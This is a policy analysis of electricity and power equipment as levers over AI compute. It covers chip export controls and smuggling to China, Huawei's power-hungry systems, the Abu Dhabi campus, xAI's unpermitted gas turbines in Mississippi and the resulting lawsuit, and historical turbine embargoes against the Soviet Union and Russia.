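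The H200 decision is a better guide to what relaxing the controls would do. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in a year. Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei, which includes chips built with foreign memory, would put the ratio much closer to one. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a million of them would still increase the compute inside China by more than half. They would be only about 4 percent of Nvidia's output for the year.

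McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States should keep the controls because Huawei can't catch Nvidia. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the controls probably explain why China can't buy or make enough chips to end its shortage, but explain less of why its chips were behind in the first place. *A big lesson of my China visit*, published by Understanding AI, concludes from visits to several Chinese AI companies that a lack of compute is holding them back.

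### Smuggled and rented chips

Chip smuggling into China has grown as the rules have tightened. Epoch AI cites a 2023 analysis that found relatively little of it, and says the restrictions of October 2023 and April 2025 increased the incentive to smuggle. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute.

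Nobody directly observes restricted chips being smuggled into China, so researchers look for mismatches in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds a much larger mismatch with Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times the value of servers from Taiwan that Taiwan reports exporting to China. That ratio alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they went next. A server made in Taiwan and shipped legally through Malaysia would produce the same mismatch.

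The prices are stronger evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia arrive in China at an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026, and say that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in all. If the gigawatt figure refers to the power the chips' servers draw, it equals roughly 1.2 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That is well above Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025, and the upper end is outside Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its claim, so outsiders can't easily check it. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has traced some of the routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

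Renting chips is easier than smuggling them, and until November it was mostly legal. The Japanese company Datasection reportedly signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion to give Tencent access to Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Fudzilla's *Chinese AI Giants skirt export ban with GPU rentals* (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. King (2026) judges that the controls are working on the whole, but calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute. By the summer of 2026, after a run of strong Chinese models, BIS was listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping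 how China rents the Nvidia chips it cannot*.

The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list, and that banks there had paused loans for related projects. A large gap remains because a chip that stays in the United States isn't an export. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the country and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over this kind of use. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

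These two ways around the controls use different countries' electricity. A smuggled chip runs on Chinese power, which no American official can cut off. A rented chip in Malaysia, Japan or Virginia needs a local grid connection, and the local authorities could refuse it or ask questions first. But a utility can measure only how much power the building draws. To find out whether the customer renting the servers is in China, it would need the cloud company's records, which BIS can demand without going through the utility.

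### Making up for weaker chips with more electricity

Companies can divide AI work among many chips, each of which does part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others. A company with slow chips can therefore match the total speed of a system with faster ones by connecting more of them, but it needs more hardware and electricity, and moving data takes more time.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 follows this approach, linking 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in one. Nvidia uses copper wires, which work only over short distances, but Huawei has to use optical links, with 14 transceivers per chip, and these also consume power. TechSpot's *Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outpace Nvidia in the AI race, study suggests* reports that the Huawei system computes nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's but uses more than four times the energy.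 Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculate that it needs 2.6 times as much power for the same work.

| | Nvidia NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Peak speed (thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second) | about 180 | 300 |
| Peak speed per chip | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Power needed for the same peak speed | 1 | 2.6 |

A one-gigawatt American campus of Nvidia NVL72 systems would hold 500,000 chips if each chip drew two kilowatts, including its share of the server. Matching its peak speed with Huawei's CloudMatrix systems would take about 1.6 million chips and 2.6 gigawatts. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the extra 1.6 gigawatts would cost about $840 million a year, roughly a tenth of the American campus's annual cost. China adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year, so it can supply the extra power.

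Extra electricity can make up for the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, but the chips themselves are harder to supply. Matching one gigawatt of an Nvidia generation that is already being replaced would take 1.6 million of them, and Huawei expects to ship only 1.5 million chips of all kinds in 2026.

The figures from Horinger are consistent with this comparison. The campus uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 2.6 times as much as the Blackwell campus in the example. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. American campuses have a similar cost per gigawatt, so each unit of compute at Horinger requires at least twice as much capital. Most of the penalty for using weaker chips therefore comes from needing more chips and buildings, and little from the power bill.

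The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips, and excluding those that used Nvidia's. Companies had complained that domestic chips raised their bills. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the policy makes sense as compensation. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a campus like Horinger would cost about $90 million a year, while the chips and buildings would cost well over $1 billion a year. Halving the electricity bill would save about 3 percent of the total. That may be enough to settle a close decision between two suppliers, but it wouldn't increase the supply of Huawei chips.

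Peak speed also overstates the larger system's performance. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next system, and data moving between distant chips will have to pass through shared links that may be congested. Some work would leave the chips waiting for data, but other work divides well under these conditions. Recent models often consist of many small "experts", only a few of which handle each piece of text, and Huawei can spread the experts over many chips that send one another very short messages. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on large systems, but finds too little evidence from real use to conclude that these systems make up for the weaker chips.

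The power penalty is likely to grow. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. Multiplied by the 2.6 above, that means a CloudMatrix system would need about 14 times as much power as a Rubin system to do the same work. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures probably measure performance on different kinds of arithmetic. At that ratio, even China would have trouble matching dozens of gigawatts of American capacity.

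For now, abundant power weakens the chip controls only slightly, by letting China keep using old, smuggled and domestic chips that an operator with little electricity might retire. It could matter much more if Chinese memory production grows quickly. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At Horinger's present efficiency, these would need about 25 to 38 gigawatts, which would strain the American grid but is well within the capacity China adds in a year. The United States could do little to restrict that electricity, because China mines its own coal and makes most of its own power equipment.

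### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates has money and energy but no chip industry. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the Emirati and US governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build it, and American companies would operate much of the capacity. The first large project there is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI. In October 2025, G42 said that the first 200 megawatts were under construction and due in 2026.

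The UAE sought chips in proportion to the campus's power capacity. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country. At two kilowatts each, 500,000 chips would draw about one gigawatt, so filling the five-gigawatt campus at that rate would take about five years.

The licenses came later and covered much less. In September 2025, Microsoft received permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to its own data centers in the UAE. In November, the Commerce Department authorized the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company with similar plans. G42's allocation would draw about 70 megawatts, or twice that if one GB300 is counted as the pair of processors Nvidia sells on a single board.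 Even the higher figure is less than 3 percent of the planned campus's power.

The US government used the licenses to get concessions. G42 and Humain had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the UAE promised to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. The UAE accepted these terms because it could not get that many chips elsewhere. Even Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill less than half of the campus, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves.

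The November 2026 rule keeps the Gulf states under this system. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS restored its license requirement for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, while formally repealing most of a Biden-era plan for licensing chips worldwide. The limit on remote access also applies in Abu Dhabi, so an operator there that rents more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute to Chinese customers needs a license for the chips it uses.

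Still, electricity gave the UAE leverage. American companies were looking for sites with power, and a government that could promise five gigawatts was in a better position than one that could offer only money. The region's energy also comes with risks that the licenses don't address. In April 2026, after the start of the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail global compute growth, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

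### Could the American grid cost the United States its lead?

Many people in Washington draw a different lesson from these cases. They argue that if the United States has chips but not power, and China the reverse, slow American permits could waste the advantage that the chip controls protect. CSIS raises this concern, and Huang's remark about empty Chinese data centers is part of the same argument. On this view, the government should speed up grid connections and be very reluctant to use electricity to restrain AI.

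The American lead over China in the quantity of AI computing power looks too large for electricity shortages to erase before 2030. Suppose the United States receives 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, matching its share of compute since 2022, and a third of those chips sit without power for a year. The rest would still provide about 11 million H100-equivalents, more than twelve times Huawei's production. Morgan Stanley forecasts that American developers will lack 34 percent of the power they need in 2028, which implies a similar proportional loss. By then, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year, and Huawei about 1 million if it has only Chinese memory.

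The concern is more convincing as it applies to where the chips go. Companies that can't get power at home have a reason to build in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where the United States must rely on license conditions and customer checks to keep Chinese users out. A power shortage could also weaken the limits on direct sales to China. The January rule allows H200 exports only if they don't reduce supply to American customers, a condition Nvidia will meet more easily if those customers are delaying orders because their buildings have no electricity.

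## xAI in Memphis: on-site gas turbines in place of the grid

Controlling grid connections gives a government little control over AI if developers can go off-grid whenever a utility makes them wait. The clearest test so far is xAI, founded by Elon Musk. The company joined SpaceX in early 2026 and is now often called SpaceXAI. It has twice brought in gas turbines rather than wait for the grid, first in Memphis, Tennessee, and then a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi.

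### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in a disused Memphis factory in 2024, 122 days after work began. Its first 100,000 H100 chips needed about 130 megawatts for the servers alone. The local grid could supply only a small part of that, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility behind the city's electricity, did not approve 150 megawatts until November. xAI filled the gap with gas turbines on trailers.

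By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center had photographed 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis site from the air, with a capacity of about 420 megawatts. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but the center's thermal images showed heat coming from 33. County officials had let the turbines run without air permits because they were temporary. In July the county issued a permit for 15 of them. By then a new substation was supplying 150 megawatts, and xAI had begun to remove other turbines. At this first site, xAI mostly used the turbines for temporary power until it could draw on the grid.

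The second plant is bigger and was set up faster. The civil rights organization NAACP later sued xAI, and the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) gives the dates. An xAI subsidiary bought the Southaven land in July 2025. On July 25, an xAI vice president wrote to Mississippi's environmental agency about the company's plans for gas turbines, and the agency replied four days later. It told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because they were "mobile" (each sat on a trailer) and "temporary" (each would stay less than 12 months), as Stan (2026) recounts in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The first three turbines were on the site by August 1.

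| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | Emails from xAI's consultants to the state |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Aerial photograph |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| May 2026 | 46 | State agency |
| July 2026 | 69 | State agreement and press reports |

The NAACP puts the capacity of the first 27 turbines at 495 megawatts or more, enough to run about 250,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at two kilowatts per chip. If the later units are similar in size, 69 turbines would have a capacity of nearly 1.3 gigawatts. The plant is across the state line from Colossus 2, the Memphis data center it powers, so Tennessee officials have no say over its permits.

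Seven months after the first turbines arrived, Mississippi's permit board approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports projected emissions of more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and over 1,300 tons of other pollutants. The company told the Memphis Flyer that the plant would supply 1.2 gigawatts and that all the temporary turbines would be gone by July 2027.

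### The permits and the lawsuit

The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce its rules in federal court. The act requires a company to get a permit before building anything that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year, and the permit must require the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. By that estimate, four turbines together producing about 70 megawatts would cross it.

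xAI kept adding turbines after the suit began. In May, the NAACP went back to court when it learned that the number had reached 33, and the state then said that the true figure was 46, according to Our Tupelo's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits*. The new filing asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued (Earthjustice, *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP.

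In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good, and submitted a declaration from the Pentagon in support, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. On October 19, the court let the federal government join but refused to dismiss the case. It held that nothing in the Clean Air Act lets the government end a citizen's lawsuit on its own authority, as Earthjustice reported in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that under federal rules the plant was not a mobile source.

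The state has not changed its position. A spokesperson told Mississippi Today that the agency was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it (Rozier, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026). On November 10, after a two-day hearing, the permit board upheld its approval of the permanent plant (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

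The agency also let 13 turbines run past the 12-month limit, three of them for up to five extra months, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. It agreed to this retirement schedule on July 30, two days before the first turbines had been there for a year. Because the limit applied to each turbine separately, a company that keeps bringing in new units can run a "temporary" power plant for much longer than a year.

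### What leaving the grid removed

Before a large customer can get grid power, the utility must do an interconnection study, which models whether its lines and power plants can serve the new load during the hour of the year when the grid is most strained. The study takes time, and the customer may have to pay for new equipment. The utility, and often the public, also learns from the study how big the site will be long before it opens. At Southaven, xAI didn't need a study to start generating power, and the agency that heard about the turbines in advance had a few days' notice.

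The utility also can no longer curtail the site's power use. A Texas law passed in 2025, for example, requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets grid operators cut them off in an emergency. Operators cannot cut power to a site that runs on its own turbines and has no grid connection.

Leaving the grid may matter less for controlling AI than it seems. American utilities generally have a duty to serve the customers in their territory. They can make a data center wait or pay for upgrades, but they have little right to turn it away because of what it does. By contrast, when a project needs an air permit, the law forbids construction until an agency approves it. By leaving the grid, xAI came to depend on a regulator that can legally refuse it instead of a utility that is supposed to serve it, though the regulator in Mississippi chose not to refuse.

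### What stayed, and whether it slowed xAI down

The other controls remained in place, but most of them had little effect on the project.

| Control | What happened at Southaven | Effect by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Air permits | State exempted the trailer turbines, then approved a permanent plant | Cleaner plant, emissions monitoring and a retirement schedule |
| Stormwater permits | xAI started building without them | Possible fine of up to $6.1 million |
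| Federal court | Judge rejected the "mobile source" defense | Legal risk, but no known shutdown |
| Gas supply | No reported refusal | None |
| Land use | Hundreds of residents turned out in February | No known delay |
| Visibility from above | Activists photographed the turbines | Evidence for the lawsuit |

Air permits changed the project more than anything else did. Earthjustice says the unpermitted plant, as it stood in October, could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The permanent plant will have a similar capacity, but its permit application projects about a quarter of that tonnage for all listed pollutants combined, excluding greenhouse gases. xAI also agreed to monitor its emissions, as Hardiman (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*. These changes matter to the neighbors, but they have not reduced the amount of computing,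 and Colossus 2 became the largest AI data center in the world during the dispute.

The fines are too small to deter a company of this size. State inspectors found in July that xAI had begun work on about 30 acres without the permits meant to keep construction runoff out of streams. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day, or $6.1 million for 244 days. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $23 million a day to own and run.

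The Clean Air Act penalties could be more serious, depending on how a court counts violations. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or $45 million for one violation lasting a year. That is about 1 percent of the annual cost of a half-gigawatt campus. If a court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, or nearly 30 percent of that cost. Judges often impose much less than the maximum, and xAI will argue that it relied on the state's letter.

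An injunction would do more than any likely fine, because it would stop the chips from running. But on October 20, five months after asking for one, the plaintiffs' lawyers still described the plant as running. A power plant like this takes a few weeks to assemble, so a lawsuit that takes more than a year can't do much to delay it.

If Mississippi had required a permit from the start, and the board had acted no faster than it did on the permanent plant, xAI could not have begun building at Southaven until March 2026, more than seven months after the first turbines actually arrived. It might have found power elsewhere in the meantime, but few sites are so close to Colossus 2. The permit requirement could therefore have delayed the project substantially without ending it, though this is a rough guess.

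Outsiders could still observe the site after it left the grid. On October 31, 2025, a thermal camera on an aircraft showed that at least nine of the 18 turbines were running, and satellite images confirmed 27 turbines on three dates in early 2026. The most exact evidence was in the state's files, where xAI's consultants had listed the first 18 turbines and their arrival dates. But counts from aerial and satellite images can quickly go out of date, as when the number of turbines rose from 27 in early April to 46 in May. None of this evidence shows how many chips the turbines power or for whom.

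The exemption that sped up the Southaven project may not be available to the next developer. The Environmental Protection Agency ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits before they run. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* includes drone footage of turbines operating at Southaven almost two weeks later. A district judge's opinion does not bind courts elsewhere, and xAI may appeal. Still, a company that copied xAI now would find it much harder to claim it acted in good faith.

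### How much of the industry is doing the same

xAI was early, but it is no longer unusual. In early 2026, the energy research firm Cleanview counted 46 planned American data centers that intended to generate their own power. They had a combined capacity of about 56 gigawatts, or around 30 percent of everything planned. About three-quarters of the generating equipment it could identify would burn gas. Many of these projects will never open, so the share of capacity that actually runs on its own power could turn out quite different.

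Data centers can generate power from gas with several kinds of machine. The xAI plant combines small industrial turbines of about 13 megawatts with trailer-mounted units of 22 to 25 megawatts derived from aircraft engines. Other developers use piston engines, or fuel cells that turn gas into electricity without burning it. The largest campuses can justify full-size power plants, in which a second turbine runs on the waste heat of the first. CSIS describes two such plants planned for Meta's two-gigawatt data center in Louisiana, and a 1.5-gigawatt gas project by ExxonMobil that would have no grid connection.

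American data centers used about 5 percent of the country's grid capacity in 2025. The insurance broker Howden estimates that if they kept to that share through 2030 and grew at current rates, they would have to get up to 58 percent of their power, or roughly 110 gigawatts, from outside the grid, as Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. Howden thinks this unlikely. The estimate implies total demand of about 190 gigawatts, and the off-grid portion alone is more than four times the 25 gigawatts or so of on-site turbines, engines and fuel cells that Morgan Stanley expects by 2028. Howden's estimate is more useful for showing how slowly the grid is growing (2 percent a year, against 19 percent for data center power) than as a forecast of off-grid construction.

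### What on-site power costs, and how long it takes

*Fast, Scalable, Clean, and Cheap Enough*, a December 2024 study by a group from the payments company Stripe and two energy firms, modeled data centers that run mainly on their own solar panels, with batteries and backup gas generators. If solar met 90 percent of demand, the electricity would cost about $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 from large off-grid gas turbines. The group thought a site could be running in around two years, and found room for more than 1,200 gigawatts in the American Southwest.

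Later estimates put the cost of gas higher and the cost of solar slightly lower. The bank BNP Paribas estimated in late 2025 that electricity from an on-site gas plant for Meta in Ohio would cost about $175 per megawatt-hour, roughly double what a typical industrial customer pays. The think tank Ember calculated the same year that solar panels and batteries in Las Vegas could meet 97 percent of constant demand for about $104 per megawatt-hour. Ember used global equipment prices, so an American developer who pays tariffs would probably spend more.

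| Source of power | Price per megawatt-hour | Time to get power |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | $83 (Epoch AI's assumption) | Months to seven years |
| Trailer-mounted gas turbines | Well above a large gas plant | Weeks, if machines are available and no permit is needed |
| Permanent on-site gas plant | $86 (2024 study) to $175 (BNP Paribas) | A year or more, plus the wait for turbines |
| Solar and batteries | $104 (Ember) to $109 (2024 study, with gas backup) | About two years |

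The price differences are small for an AI company. On the one-gigawatt campus in Epoch AI's cost model, paying $175 instead of $83 would add about $650 million a year, slightly less than the cost of leaving the chips idle for a month. The premium for solar in the 2024 study, about $160 million a year, is roughly the cost of leaving them idle for a week.

The times in the table are less certain than the prices. CSIS found that a gas plant could be built in as little as a year, but that a large turbine ordered in 2025 would be unlikely to be running before 2030. xAI avoided that wait by using small, movable turbines that already existed, but the supply of those is limited. Arshad quotes Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who expects at least half of data center projects to miss their developers' one-to-two-year schedules.

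### When the state tells data centers to bring their own power

Some states now have "bring your own power" laws, which require large data centers to arrange their own new generation instead of drawing on the existing supply, as xAI did by choice. Arshad reports that Delaware acted in August 2026. The main motive is concern about electricity bills. She cites a Cornell University study of four American grids, which found that data centers paid only 38 percent of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025.

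These laws can affect oversight in opposite ways. If the new power plant connects to the public grid, the utility still studies the connection and can still curtail the data center. The state can also stop the data center from opening if its developer has no power plant. If the data center builds off-grid, the law removes it from the utility's control. A legislator who wants to protect household bills may be happy with either result, but one who wants to be able to switch off a data center in an emergency should prefer the grid connection.

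Other states have made it easier to operate off the grid. In 2025, New Hampshire passed a law that frees off-grid electricity suppliers from most utility regulation. West Virginia passed one the same year that encourages data centers with their own small grids and exempts them from county and town zoning rules that would otherwise still apply. Local control can matter a great deal where it remains. In November 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and a site with its own gas plant also gives them noise and exhaust to object to.

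### Fixed plants that need fuel and permission

People who see electricity as a useful point of control argue that a data center is easy to find and hard to move even when it has its own power plant. The evidence from Southaven mostly supports them. The trailer-mounted turbines each weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about 100 feet long. Workers set them on concrete pads and connected them to transformers, gas lines and water pipes. xAI can remove the turbines, as it has promised to do, but it can't move the data center with them.

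A gas plant also depends on a pipeline. CSIS attributes much of the growth in Texas and the Southeast to existing pipelines and easier permits, which suggests that developers can't build gas plants anywhere they like. One company usually owns the pipeline, and a regulator must approve new pipelines. New Mexico officials used this power to refuse a pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, but officials had no wish to use it at Southaven.

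Solar panels and batteries remove most of the need for fuel, but they take up a lot of land. A gigawatt of nearly constant solar power needs perhaps five gigawatts of panels. At about five acres per megawatt, those would cover some 25,000 acres, or 40 square miles, almost twice the area of Manhattan. The whole Southaven plant occupies 114 acres. A solar campus would need few air permits and no pipeline, but its developer would have to buy or lease all that land, and the site would be easy to find in satellite images.

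Each of these sites is inside some government's territory, but that government has to want to use the power this gives it. In Mississippi, the state excused the turbines from permits, and the federal government tried to end the lawsuit that challenged them. xAI's experience therefore shows that a developer can leave the grid quickly when officials are willing to help, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if they refused. Even a hostile air agency could act only on grounds of pollution, so a developer could remove most of the agency's reasons to refuse by switching to fuel cells or solar panels.

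## Embargoes on turbines and fuel

Permits and grid connections give a government power only over sites in its own territory, but the equipment and fuel used to generate the electricity are often imported. A data center in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia may run on American, German or Japanese turbines, and some countries import their gas by ship. A government that wanted to hold back AI abroad could try to embargo these goods, as the United States does with chips. The embargo would work only if a few cooperating suppliers controlled the goods and the target could not replace them quickly. Western governments tried to restrict turbines in 1981 and after 2014, with poor results both times.

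### The Soviet gas pipeline

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union planned a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. It was to carry 40 billion cubic meters a year, enough to fuel about 25 gigawatts of modern power plants. Gas loses pressure as it travels, so the first line needed 42 stations where turbines would drive compressors. French, German, Italian and British companies won most of the orders. Hardt and Gold (1982) note in *Soviet Gas Pipeline* that these companies all relied on General Electric's patents for a crucial part of the turbines, the spinning rotor.

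After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned American sales of equipment for moving and refining oil and gas. Multinational Monitor (1982) reported that the ban stopped GE from carrying out a $175 million contract with three of the European companies. But several European firms held licenses to use GE's technology, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) found that one of them, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, had the facilities to make the rotors. In June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign companies to keep licensees from supplying the equipment.

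According to the formal objections of the European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, the new rules barred foreign companies from re-exporting American equipment to the Soviet Union without US permission. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies needed permission even for goods with nothing American in them. The rules also covered foreign products based on American technical data if the maker paid royalties to an American firm, however long ago the data had left the country. The United States claims similar authority today when it restricts chips that foreign factories make with American tools and software.

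The Community replied that a state may regulate its own territory and nationals, but that goods and technology have no nationality. It also noted that American law discouraged US companies from joining other countries' boycotts. Even some of the administration's lawyers doubted that the law reached this far, according to *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2016).

European governments backed their companies. A French subsidiary of the Texas company Dresser shipped compressors on the French government's orders. The law journal article *Dresser Industries* treats the case as a failure of foreign policy trade controls. In September, a Soviet freighter left Glasgow with six turbines, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982). The United States barred the companies involved from buying American oil and gas equipment. Reagan lifted the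 sanctions in November, after the allies agreed to review their trade with the Soviet bloc.

The Reagan administration had predicted a delay of up to two years, but the gas began to flow in 1984, as planned. The embargo also gave the Soviet Union new reasons to finish the project. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) said that completing the pipeline had become a matter of national prestige, and the European Community warned that the sanctions would push the Soviets to develop their own turbines.

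The rotors were close to a chokepoint because so few factories could make them. The American embargo failed largely because one of those factories was in France and the French government disagreed with the policy. The chip controls have gone better partly because the Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. Other pipeline equipment was never a chokepoint. A spokesperson for Caterpillar, which made pipelaying machines, complained, "If you can't buy from Caterpillar, you simply buy from Komatsu." Hardt and Gold record that Komatsu went on to sign contracts for 900 of the machines.

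### Siemens turbines in Crimea

Russia needed new power plants in Crimea after annexing it in 2014, because the peninsula had depended on electricity from mainland Ukraine. EU sanctions banned supplies of energy equipment to Crimea, but European companies could still sell turbines for power plants elsewhere in Russia. A Siemens joint venture in Russia built four turbines and sold them to Technopromexport, a state-owned company, officially for use in Taman, just across the strait from Crimea. According to Akin Gump's *Russia Sanctions*, the buyer had to promise not to send the turbines, or power from them, to Crimea.

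The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in June 2015 that the turbines were really meant for Crimea, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group. Siemens delivered them anyway in the summer of 2016. A year later, Siemens said it had credible information that all four had been modified and moved to Crimea in breach of the contracts. Technopromexport said it sold the turbines to another company after Siemens declined to buy them back (UNIAN's *Russia's TPE says Siemens declined to buy back turbines*).

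Siemens stopped delivering power equipment to state-controlled Russian customers and went to court in Moscow. DW's *Siemens sells Russia firm over turbine scandal* (2017) reported that it also gave up its stake in a Russian maker of control systems. The EU sanctioned three companies and three people, including a deputy energy minister. But the turbines stayed in place, and the two plants built around them reached their full capacity of about 940 megawatts in 2019, nearly enough for a one-gigawatt AI campus.

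Journalists had identified the likely destination of these turbines a year before delivery, whereas smuggled chips are hard to find. The embargo failed because the buyer's government wanted the turbines in Crimea, and no court or inspector in Russia was likely to enforce the buyer's promise to use them elsewhere. A condition on where a buyer may use a machine is weak against a state that intends to break it. To keep turbines out of Crimea, the EU would probably have had to ban all turbine sales to Russia.

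A turbine maker keeps some influence after a sale. The hottest parts of a large turbine wear out after about three or four years of constant use, and owners often rely on the maker for replacements and engineers. Withholding service would therefore eventually hurt the owner, but other companies also make spare parts, and an AI company can do a lot of computing in three years.

### Who makes large gas turbines

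Today, GE Vernova (which General Electric spun off in 2024), Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have about 66 percent of the world's gas turbine manufacturing capacity, according to BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, which also counts 23 other manufacturers. Martos (2024), in *Leading three manufacturers providing two-thirds of turbines for gas-fired power plants*, found that the three companies had nearly the same share among plants under construction.

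| Maker | Home country | Orders waiting in 2026 | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | United States | 122 gigawatts, including reservations | Selling slots for 2032 |
| Siemens Energy | Germany | 69 gigawatts | About three years |
| Mitsubishi | Japan | 35 gigawatts of large turbines | Signing contracts for 2031–34 |

The GE Vernova figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (2026). GE Vernova shipped 5 gigawatts in the third quarter and would need six years to fill its orders at that pace. The other two backlog figures come from Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026), and Mitsubishi's delivery dates come from S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

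The shortage may not last. GE Vernova signed 11 gigawatts of orders and reservations in the third quarter, down from 20 in the second (Utility Dive, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, 2026). But Siemens Energy thinks demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, 2026). BloombergNEF expects the industry's annual capacity to grow by more than half by 2030, to 102 gigawatts, and warns that it could then have too many factories. Luckow (*Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, 2026) expects growth of only about 30 percent.

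These waits hold back many projects, but the manufacturers are choosing customers for commercial reasons. To use the shortage to control AI, the American, German and Japanese governments would have to license exports together. Export controls would also harm many people who have nothing to do with AI. Only about 20 percent of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centers, and most of the rest are traditional customers such as utilities. A rule against AI use would also be very hard to enforce, because a utility could buy a turbine for its public grid and then sell the power to a data center.

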